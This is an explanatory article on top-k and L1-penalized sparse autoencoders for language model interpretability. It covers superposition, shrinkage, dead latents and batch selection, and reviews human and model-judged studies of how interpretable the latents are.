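# Interpretability of latents in top-k and L1-penalized sparse autoencoders

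## What are top-k and L1 sparse autoencoders, and what is an interpretable latent?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Ideally, each latent matches one feature, meaning one property that the larger network represents, so that a person could look at the few active latents and know what the network is representing at that moment.

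L1 and top-k sparse autoencoders differ in how they limit the number of active latents. An L1 autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the total size of its latent activations. A top-k autoencoder instead keeps the k largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Top-k autoencoders usually reconstruct the original activations better, but it is harder to establish whether their latents are also more interpretable.

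### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

A neuron is easier to interpret if it responds to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns little from their activations.

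The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and a token's activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature also looks like weak activation of many others. This interference stays low if features are rare, since few of them are active together.

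Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

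Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Finding many latents that seem interpretable is therefore rather weak evidence for superposition, the theory that motivated these methods.

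### The encoder, the decoder and three ways to make them sparse

If superposition is roughly right, undoing it is a problem of sparse coding: given only the activation vectors, find a dictionary such that every vector is close to a sum of a few entries. Conventional methods search for the right entries afresh for each input, which does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one learned encoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the L1 version as

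$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where x is the activation vector and z holds the activations of the latents. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent and decides, with the bias b_enc, when that latent fires. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. The vector b_pre is a learned offset, and the ReLU function turns negative values into zero. Nothing so far forces z to be sparse. The training loss has to do that:

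$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient λ. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which would be more natural to penalise. Small changes in the weights change the sum but not the number of active latents, so only the sum has a gradient that is useful for training.

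Training could lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column to compensate. L1 autoencoders therefore usually hold the columns at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describes another remedy, which leaves the lengths free but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Neither remedy prevents shrinkage, in which the penalty also lowers the activations of latents that should fire strongly.

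The top-k autoencoder keeps the decoder and drops the penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets all others to zero. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the values of the other latents for that token as well as on how well it matches the input. The error signal also flows back only through the k selected latents, so a latent that is never selected can stay dead. Gao and colleagues counter this with a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to predict the remaining error.

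A top-k autoencoder keeps exactly k latents for every token, even though some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead apply the limit to a whole batch in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For B tokens, their autoencoder keeps the B × k largest activations across the batch. In a batch of two tokens with k = 2, for example, the first token's latents might have activations of 9, 7, 6 and 1, and the second's 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Top-k keeps 9 and 7 for the first token, and 4 and 1 for the second. Batch top-k keeps 9, 7, 6 and 4, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

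After training, a latent's activation should not depend on which other texts are in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold. They set it by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. In one of their autoencoders, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens that activated the fewest latents were mainly the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information.

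Most comparisons also include three other designs. A Gated autoencoder uses one path to determine whether a latent fires and another to determine how strongly. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it. A Matryoshka autoencoder changes the loss so that each of several nested portions of the dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 200 autoencoders, includes a Matryoshka version that also uses batch top-k selection.

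### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An autoencoder's width is the total number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In a top-k autoencoder, L0 equals k, so the researcher sets it directly. L0 in an L1 autoencoder depends on the researcher's choice of the penalty weight λ and has to be measured afterwards.

λ influences L0 but does not determine it. Anthropic trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on the residual stream (the running vector that successive layers read and add to) of a four-layer language model. L0 was about 82 at λ = 2, 33 at λ = 5 and 9 at λ = 10, while the normalised error rose from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. At a different site in a four-layer model, λ = 5 gave an L0 of 70. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents cut L0 by 30% and changed the error by less than 1%.

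L0 affects almost everything else one might measure. Latents from an autoencoder with 200 active latents per token differ from those in an autoencoder with 20 for reasons unrelated to L1 or top-k. Comparisons therefore aim for matched sparsity, meaning about the same L0 on both sides. Gao and colleagues could not hit an exact L0 with designs other than top-k, so they interpolated between runs. Bussmann and colleagues left JumpReLU out of their fixed-L0 comparison for the same reason, and they fault the paper that introduced JumpReLU for directly comparing autoencoders with quite different sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several autoencoders of each kind, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing whole curves.

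Comparisons of reconstruction error also need to match dictionary width, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 has a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal no structure. Better reconstruction at the same L0 improves fidelity, but it cannot by itself show that the latents are more interpretable.

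### Red, red and square, or something in between

Suppose a network processes objects that are red or blue and square or round, and represents each of these four properties as a unit vector at right angles to the others. A red square produces the vector red + square. The table gives the activations of three latents that an autoencoder might learn from these vectors.

| Input | "Red" latent | "Red and square" latent | Mixed latent |
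|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red round | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Blue round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "red" latent is a single-feature latent. It fires for one feature, and its decoder direction is that feature's direction. The "red and square" latent is composed, meaning it represents a conjunction and fires only when both parts are present. The mixed latent fires for anything red or square, so an observer who sees an activation of 0.71 cannot tell whether the input was a red ball or a blue box. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction when they call "cat" and "car" two features but "cat + car" a mixture of features.

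The decoder direction alone does not determine whether a latent is composed or mixed. Both latents in the table have the same decoder direction, halfway between red and square. They differ only in the encoder, where the composed latent has a longer direction and a negative bias that together cancel its response to either property alone. In a top-k autoencoder, selecting only the highest-scoring latents can have the same effect as the bias. Suppose the autoencoder has four such halfway latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and k = 1. For a red square, the matching latent scores 1.41 and the next highest score 0.71, so only the matching latent stays active, and each latent behaves as a composed one.

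Mixed latents are a failure. Composed latents are harder to assess, because "red squares" is a clear description and a judge who rates descriptions will rate it well. But a dictionary of such conjunctions doesn't show that the network has one direction for red, which it uses for both squares and balls.

Sparsity favours conjunctions under both methods. Single-feature latents need two activations of 1 to reconstruct a red square, an L1 penalty of 2, while the composed latent needs one activation of 1.41. A top-k autoencoder with k = 1 can reconstruct the square only with the composed latent; with k = 2, both codes reconstruct it perfectly and the loss is the same. Limited width works against conjunctions, because five colours and three shapes need eight single-feature latents but fifteen composed ones, and the gap grows with every further property. In absorption, a related distortion, a general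 latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers.

The colours and shapes come from Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note that distinguishes superposition from composition. The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used this idea to build synthetic data with five colours and three shapes, and reported that autoencoders learn composed latents instead of the true features. In later discussion, one author conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones the post had claimed, so the autoencoder was not really composing anything on that data.

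To call a latent composed, we must know what the elementary features are. Toy models do not remove this difficulty, because the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include combinations such as "cat + car". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network may well use properties that humans do not understand. They lean towards a third, somewhat circular definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Nobody has a list of a language model's features under any of these definitions, so every test of whether a latent represents a single feature has to use a substitute for such a list.

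### From handwritten digits to language models

Hard selection is older than the use of autoencoders on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits and toys, kept the k largest hidden units, and used the result to classify the images. Interpretation was not the aim. They did, however, prove a condition under which picking the k largest values finds exactly the right dictionary entries. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two decoder directions of length one, and let z₁ and z_k be the strongest and the weakest of the k true activations. Selection is certain to succeed if

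$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

Interference from the other active entries can lower a true entry's score, or raise a false one's, by at most kμz₁. If that is no more than half of the weakest true activation, no false entry can score higher than a true one. This condition is strict, since with k = 32 and activations of equal strength, no two directions may overlap by more than 1/64. Selection may still succeed when the condition fails, but it is no longer guaranteed. Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in the activations of large language models.

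Researchers applied L1 autoencoders to language models first. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* extracted a large number of interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues reported similar work the same year. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI revived the k-sparse design and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of those latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in their tests without countermeasures. They considered the fixed k a limitation and said that ideally one would constrain only the average number of active latents. Batch top-k, introduced later that year, constrains only this average.

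By 2026 the L1 autoencoder was mainly a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues, who warn that comparisons against it partly measure shrinkage rather than dictionary quality. Researchers developed many of these successive designs to improve reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues did not directly assess whether people could interpret their autoencoder's latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as top-k latents because the architectures are so similar.

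## How does hard selection change when a latent fires?

The effect of each method on an activation is easiest to calculate when the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each other. Let a_i be the inner product of the input with decoder direction i. This score measures how much of that direction the input contains. The reconstruction error then splits into one term per latent, and the L1 loss becomes

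$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left[(a_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i\right] + \text{constant}$$

The derivative of each term with respect to z_i is −2(a_i − z_i) + λ, which is zero at z_i = a_i − λ/2. Activations cannot be negative, so the best choice is

$$z_i = \max(a_i - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

An L1 penalty applies soft thresholding, which subtracts λ/2 from every activation and sets those below λ/2 to zero. A ReLU encoder with a bias of −λ/2 does exactly this, as *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of an autoencoder with one latent and λ = 1, which reconstructs 1/2 when the true value is 1.

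Top-k has no penalty, so the loss is just the error. An active latent adds no error if z_i = a_i, and an inactive one adds a_i². The loss is therefore lowest when the k largest scores pass through unchanged and the rest become zero, which is hard thresholding.

The table applies these rules to two inputs. Input A has scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and input B has scores of 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
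|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.8 | 2.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0 | 1.1, 1.0, 0, 0 |
| Batch top-k, four slots for both inputs | 3.0, 1.2, 0 | 1.1, 1.0, 0, 0 |
| L1, λ = 1.9 | 2.05, 0.25, 0 | 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 |

On input A, L1 with λ = 0.8 and top-2 select the same two latents, but the squared error is 0.48 for L1 and 0.16 for top-2. On input B, L1 keeps all four latents, while top-2 keeps two. Batch top-k happens to select the same latents as top-2 here, because each input has two of the four largest scores in the batch.

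With λ = 0.8, L1 has six active latents across the two inputs and the other rules have four, so their sparsity is not matched. Raising λ to 1.9 moves the L1 threshold to 0.95 and leaves the same four latents active as batch top-k. Whatever the scores, when the directions are orthonormal and L0 is matched, L1 and batch top-k each apply a single cutoff to the same scores, so each latent fires on the same inputs under both rules and differs only in strength. If trained autoencoders differ in more than strength, the cause must be something this idealised case leaves out, such as overlapping directions or the different dictionaries that the two losses produce.

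Per-token top-k differs even in the idealised case, because its cutoff varies. Gao and colleagues note that, without an encoder bias, it is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold adjusts for each input until exactly k latents are active. It is doubtful that a fixed k suits language. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, a rough measure of how many concepts it takes to describe them, and found that it rises steadily with a token's position in the text.

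### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by checking whether different activation values would improve the reconstruction. They ran the encoder, then froze the decoder and the set of active latents. They adjusted only the values of those latents, keeping them positive, to minimise the squared error. The activations rose on average in L1 autoencoders but showed no tendency to rise or fall in top-k autoencoders, where the adjustments were also smaller.

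The adjustment improved reconstruction in both kinds of autoencoder, but it closed only part of the gap between them. In the orthonormal example it would close the gap completely, because the L1 activations at λ = 1.9 would return to 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the values batch top-k already has. The remaining gap in the trained autoencoders must therefore come from the choice of active latents or from the decoder directions. At least for reconstruction, L1 training produces a worse code as well as weaker activations. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues also report that training with a low L1 penalty and applying a hard cutoff afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a penalty high enough to give the same sparsity.

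A small replication suggests a larger role for shrinkage. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained both kinds of autoencoder on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. With about four active latents in each, refinement raised the L1 activations by 22.5% and cut the error by 91.2%. The top-k activations changed by −0.05% on average, and the error fell by 64.8%. Bal gives average errors of 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for top-k in these settings. Applying the percentage reductions to those averages gives roughly 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for top-k, so L1 would have the lower error after refinement. We therefore can't assume that L1 always learns a worse dictionary, although a result from an eight-dimensional toy network may not carry over to language models.

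Shrinkage distorts comparisons of strength between latents. The two active latents of input A have a true ratio of 2.5 to 1, but at λ = 1.9 their ratio is more than 8 to 1. Shrinkage does not by itself make a latent mixed, because subtracting a constant leaves the latent's direction unchanged.

### Latents close to the cutoff

Whether an L1 latent fires depends only on its own score, but a top-k latent can also stop firing because another latent's score has risen. Suppose rewording the text behind input B swaps the scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Top-2 then drops the latent whose score fell from 1.0 to 0.9, while L1 with λ = 0.8 keeps both latents.

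In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents drop out in this way. They trained top-k autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, paraphrased a set of texts, and checked which latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, stayed active 64.5% of the time at k = 32 and 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary width made almost no difference. Reconstruction error fell as k grew, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

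The cause seems to be scores crowding around the cutoff. The last selected score and the first rejected one differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of examples at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. Under paraphrase, the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. In a toy autoencoder with k = 13, Bal found that even rounding differences between the Windows and Linux builds of the same software changed the number of latents that matched a known feature but never fired for it from three to four.

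Some dropouts are correct, because a latent may represent a particular word that the paraphrase removes. Huang and colleagues focus on top-k autoencoders, so their results do not establish that L1 latents drop out less often. An L1 latent whose score is barely above its threshold can drop out just as easily. But a top-k latent can also drop out because the scores of unrelated latents change, which makes its inactivity weaker evidence that its feature is absent.

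### Are top-k latents purer, or only missing their weak activations?

Gao and colleagues claim that top-k makes a latent's random activating examples more monosemantic by setting small activations to zero. These examples are drawn from all the text on which the latent fires, so they include many weak activations that a list of its strongest examples would leave out. Weak activations are usually the hardest to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that early work found latents especially interpretable in their highest activation quantiles.

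*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines one such latent, which fires where the word "board" is due to be repeated from earlier in the text. The strong activations fit this description closely, but many of the weak ones do not. According to the paper, some of these weak activations were looser instances of the same pattern that the simple automatic check had missed, and others probably came from interference between overlapping features, which superposition predicts. Removing the weak activations would therefore remove some genuine detections along with any errors caused by interference.

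Removing weak activations does not change the latent's direction in either case. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, a cutoff of 1 would turn the mixed latent into a composed one that fires only for red squares. Every random example would then fit one short description, but the decoder direction would still be halfway between red and square. Another latent might point exactly along red and fire at 1 for red objects and at 0.2 for orange ones because the two directions overlap. A cutoff of 0.5 would make this latent a better detector of red, and its decoder direction was already correct. After these cutoffs, random examples from the two latents would look equally clean.

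The proposed mechanism also has a problem, because at matched sparsity both autoencoders have the same total number of activations, so top-k cannot remove weak ones without adding others elsewhere. In the orthonormal case, batch top-k and L1 use the same threshold. Per-token top-k even has to keep some very weak activations. If an input's only scores are 3.0 and 0.1, top-2 keeps the 0.1, although it drops the 0.9 from input B.

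Still, Gao and colleagues found that, at the same width and similar L0, simple text patterns accounted for a larger share of top-k activations than of L1 activations. The two methods may learn different encoder and decoder directions, which would explain this more plausibly than the removal of small values alone. The remaining gap in the refinement experiment also suggests this. Applying a hard cutoff to trained L1 autoencoders before comparing their random examples with those of top-k autoencoders would help to separate the two effects. Even with top-k, Gao and colleagues say that a large fraction of their latents' random activations, especially in GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic".

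### Latents that never win a place

Selection also determines which latents learn. For an active latent with decoder direction d_i, the reconstruction loss has the gradients

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, (x - \hat{x})$$

The gradient on z_i passes back to the encoder and adjusts which inputs the latent fires on. The gradient on d_i adjusts what the latent adds to the reconstruction. If top-k rejects the latent, its activation is fixed at zero, so no gradient reaches its encoder direction and the gradient on d_i is also zero. This is harmless on any one token, since a latent should learn from the inputs it fires on. But a latent that is rejected on every token never changes, while the selected latents keep fitting the data better. The rejected latent is then dead, and it becomes less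 and less likely to be selected.

L1 autoencoders also have dead latents, because a ReLU passes no gradient when its output is zero. Gao and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders that had about as few dead latents as their top-k ones, or fewer, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function. In the GPT-2 runs, they reset dead L1 latents four times during training, while for the top-k autoencoders they relied on the auxiliary loss.

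That loss works as follows. Gao and colleagues typically count a latent as dead once 10 million tokens have passed without it firing. For each token they take the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512 of them, and use these to build an estimate ê of the error e = x − x̂ that the ordinary reconstruction left. They then train on

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{32}$$

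This loss gives the dead latents a gradient, which turns them towards whatever the active ones fail to reconstruct. Once a dead latent matches some inputs well enough, it is selected among the top k and trains normally again. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the same method where latents from several layers share one budget. In Gao and colleagues' tests, most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining this loss with initialising each encoder direction to match its decoder direction.

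*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the auxiliary loss applies only to latents that already count as dead, and adds a similar loss for latents that fire too rarely. Even with the auxiliary loss, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, found more dead latents in batch top-k autoencoders at an L0 of 15. Most of these still fired occasionally, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Dead latents do not make the live ones harder to interpret, but they reduce the width in use, so two autoencoders with the same nominal width may differ in how finely they can divide up the features.

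### Competition across a whole batch

During batch top-k training, latents compete across tokens. At inference, Bussmann and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold, so each latent fires whenever its own score is high enough, regardless of other latents or tokens. A threshold of 0.95, for example, would give the same cutoff as L1 with λ = 1.9, without the subtraction. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing top-k with a fixed threshold, on autoencoders trained with per-token top-k. The threshold worked as well as top-k when it left fewer active latents on average than the k used in training, and worse when it left more.

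Competition during training can still shape the dictionary. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that selection across a batch creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very large activations crowd out latents that fire often at moderate strength. If input A's scores were ten times larger, at 30, 12 and 4, input A would take three of the four slots and input B would keep only its 1.1. The latents behind 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 would learn nothing from input B, even though its content had not changed. Per-token top-2 would still keep two latents for each input.

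To test the idea, Oozeer and colleagues ranked latents by statistics such as their overall activation across the batch, and let only the highest-ranked ones compete. They trained these autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best variants had two to three times as many latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, and they showed less absorption. But they left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for batch top-k, and beat it in only two of four probing comparisons. Batch top-k also had the highest explanation score. The results show that restricting the competition changes the dictionary, but not that the excluded latents were rare and uninformative or that the frequent ones were easier to interpret. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they found no evidence of better interpretability.

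They designed a more direct test with synthetic data, controlling how often and how strongly each feature appeared. Batch top-k explained about 99% of the variance, but their own method trained unstably and did much worse, so they never counted which features each method recovered. The high figure for batch top-k doesn't show whether it recovered the weak features, because these contribute little variance and an autoencoder could miss many of them and still score well.

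*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) provides better evidence for a related problem. A latent's score depends on the length, or norm, of the token's activation vector as well as on its direction, so tokens with large norms can take up many of the slots in a batch. The norm has little effect on the language model itself, which normalises activations before each layer uses them. The paper compares a standard batch top-k autoencoder on Qwen3-8B with one whose scores depended much less on the norm. The two autoencoders reconstructed activations equally well. The standard latents with no counterpart in the modified autoencoder were 22 times more active on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms than on the quarter with the smallest. The best single latent for a known concept identified it with 67% accuracy on average in the standard autoencoder and 81% in the modified one, although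 a language model judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable in each.

Batch selection is only part of the cause, because the modified score also improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points under per-token top-k, where tokens do not compete with each other. Gao and colleagues avoid most of the problem by scaling every input to length one before training, and batch top-k could use the same step. Scaling would not stop rare, strong latents from crowding out frequent, weaker ones. Oozeer and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether this crowding out happens, but it is unfinished.

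## Do people and language models find top-k latents easier to explain?

In February 2024, Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which is little larger for strong activations than for moderate ones. This improved reconstruction at a given L0 but made the latents much harder to interpret. When researchers applied top-k to language models a few months later, it also improved reconstruction, so they had to check whether its latents were harder to interpret too.

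Top-k latents do not seem to be consistently easier to explain than L1 latents. In the comparisons published so far, they were either about as easy to explain or somewhat easier, and the size of the advantage depends on the test and on what the researchers held fixed. Most of the evidence dates from 2024, when few groups had much practice training top-k autoencoders, and the language models used as judges were small even for that time.

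### Short text patterns as explanations

An explanation score usually starts with a language model reading passages on which a latent fires and describing the latent in plain English. The model then uses the description to predict the latent's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that early versions of this score can reward overly broad descriptions. For a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the description "the word stop" scores well, although the latent stays inactive on most uses of the word. The description has high recall because it covers nearly all of the latent's firings, but low precision because the latent fires on few of the cases the description covers.

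Measuring precision with a large language model took too much compute, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that needs less and describes a latent by a set of short text patterns. The method takes up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires and cuts each from the front to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half the original strength or more. For example, "They told me you can't stop" would shrink to "can't stop", because "stop" alone does not activate the latent. The method then replaces each remaining token with padding, and if the latent still fires, that token becomes a wildcard. Gao and colleagues measured recall on a second random sample of up to 16 firings.

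On GPT-2 small, the patterns for top-k latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents at the same width and similar L0. Precision was slightly lower, at a little over 0.9 times the L1 value. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the patterns for L1 latents had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Multiplying the precision by 0.9 and the recall by 1.5 gives 0.54 and 0.60, which raises F1 to 0.57. Gao and colleagues also report a better F1 for top-k, and they interpret this as evidence that top-k latents have fewer spurious activations.

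Higher recall could mean that top-k latents are cleaner, or that more of them respond to particular words. A latent that fires on one phrase and on assorted unrelated text will have low recall, because patterns from 16 firings can't cover the unrelated text. But a latent for a broad idea such as regret will also have low recall, because people express regret in too many ways for those patterns to cover.

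Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only very simple patterns. For one of their two example latents, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, but for the other, precision was only 0.06 and recall 0.05. So the result is good evidence that top-k latents are easier to describe with short phrases, and weaker evidence that they are easier to understand.

### Blind ratings by people

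Anthropic ran the first direct test with human raters in June 2024. Members of the team rated 100 latents from L1, Gated and top-k autoencoders without knowing which run each latent came from. They scored how consistently the activating examples fitted one pattern, from 1 for no discernible pattern to 5 for a clear pattern with no exceptions. They also rated complexity, from a single token such as an opening bracket to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no discernible difference between the runs and concluded that any real difference must be slight.

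A sample of 100 is too small to support much more than that. Suppose each of four runs contributed 25 latents and the ratings had a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two runs' averages would then have a standard error of about 0.28, so the test could easily miss a true difference of half a point on a five-point scale. Anthropic also says that its own error bars are probably too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible latents can shift an average considerably.

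The raters also did not see the weakest activations, because these are noticeably different in gated and top-k latents than in L1 latents and would have revealed which method produced a latent. Anthropic also doubted that weak activations need to be interpretable. But Gao and colleagues had claimed that top-k makes latents cleaner by removing small activations, and a test that hides those activations can't confirm or refute this. It suggests only that the strong and middling activations are about equally consistent under both methods.

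A larger study a month later showed raters the full range of activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder in *Jumping Ahead* and compared it with top-k and Gated ones on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. All the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents. For each design, the researchers picked autoencoders at three layers, three sites within each layer and three levels of L0 (close to 20, 75 and 150), for a total of 81 autoencoders across the three designs. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was mostly monosemantic.

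The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs. With 135 ratings per design, if about half the answers are "yes", a difference of less than about 12 percentage points in that share between two designs could be due to chance. The test is therefore coarse, but it included the weak activations and compared autoencoders of similar L0.

*Jumping Ahead* has no L1 baseline. The nearest substitute is the Gated design, which trains with an L1 penalty but avoids most of the shrinkage. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference in interpretability between Gated and L1 latents. Together, the two studies suggest that people would find L1 and top-k latents about equally interpretable. This inference is loose, however, because two differences that are each too small to detect could add up to one that matters.

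### Descriptions scored by language models

Language models can rate far more latents than people can. In June 2024, Anthropic also ran 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs through Clerp, its automatic interpretation system. Clerp wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so it depended on both whether the latent fired and how strongly.

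Latents from a top-k autoencoder with k = 20 scored as well as those from an L1 autoencoder with a lower L0 and far worse reconstruction. The lower L0 probably favoured L1, because sparser autoencoders tend to get higher explanation scores, and Anthropic had also put less work into optimising the top-k run. Top-k might therefore have scored higher in a fairer comparison. However, Anthropic warns that top-k latents may have been easier to predict simply because they had far fewer weak activations. If so, the equal scores would overstate how well the explanations fit the rest of the activations.

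Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same general approach on a much larger scale, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. They converted activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gave them to Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller language models. The model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to predict the latent's value on each token. The average correlation between predicted and actual values rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU autoencoders, and apparently again from JumpReLU to top-k. Correlations varied much more among latents of the same design than between designs.

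These small differences are hard to interpret, partly because the averages pool autoencoders of very different sparsity. Gemini Flash also predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions. It did not see the true activations again, but a high score on those passages does not show that the description would work on new text.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench for controlled comparisons. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds: L1, top-k, batch top-k, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-anneal. The p-anneal penalty starts as L1 and moves during training towards a count of the active latents. They trained each kind on a middle layer of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

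Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for every combination, though designs that rely on a penalty could miss these targets. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order each time. The benchmark has one measure of reconstruction, one explanation score, and six measures that test whether latents pick out known concepts or give separate control over them.

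To compute the explanation score, GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 non-dead latents from each autoencoder. Before describing a latent, it reads passages with the activating tokens marked. Some contain the latent's strongest activations, and others are sampled in proportion to activation strength. It then receives 14 unmarked sequences in random order and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Two contain top activations, two come from the sample weighted by strength, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same score to study autoencoders in pairs.

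The mix of sequences narrows the useful range of scores. If the latent fires on none of the ten random sequences, a judge that always predicts "inactive" gets 10 out of 14 right and scores 0.71, so most of the difference between a useless description and a perfect one lies between 0.71 and 1. A gap of 0.02 between two designs would amount to about one extra correct prediction for every four latents.

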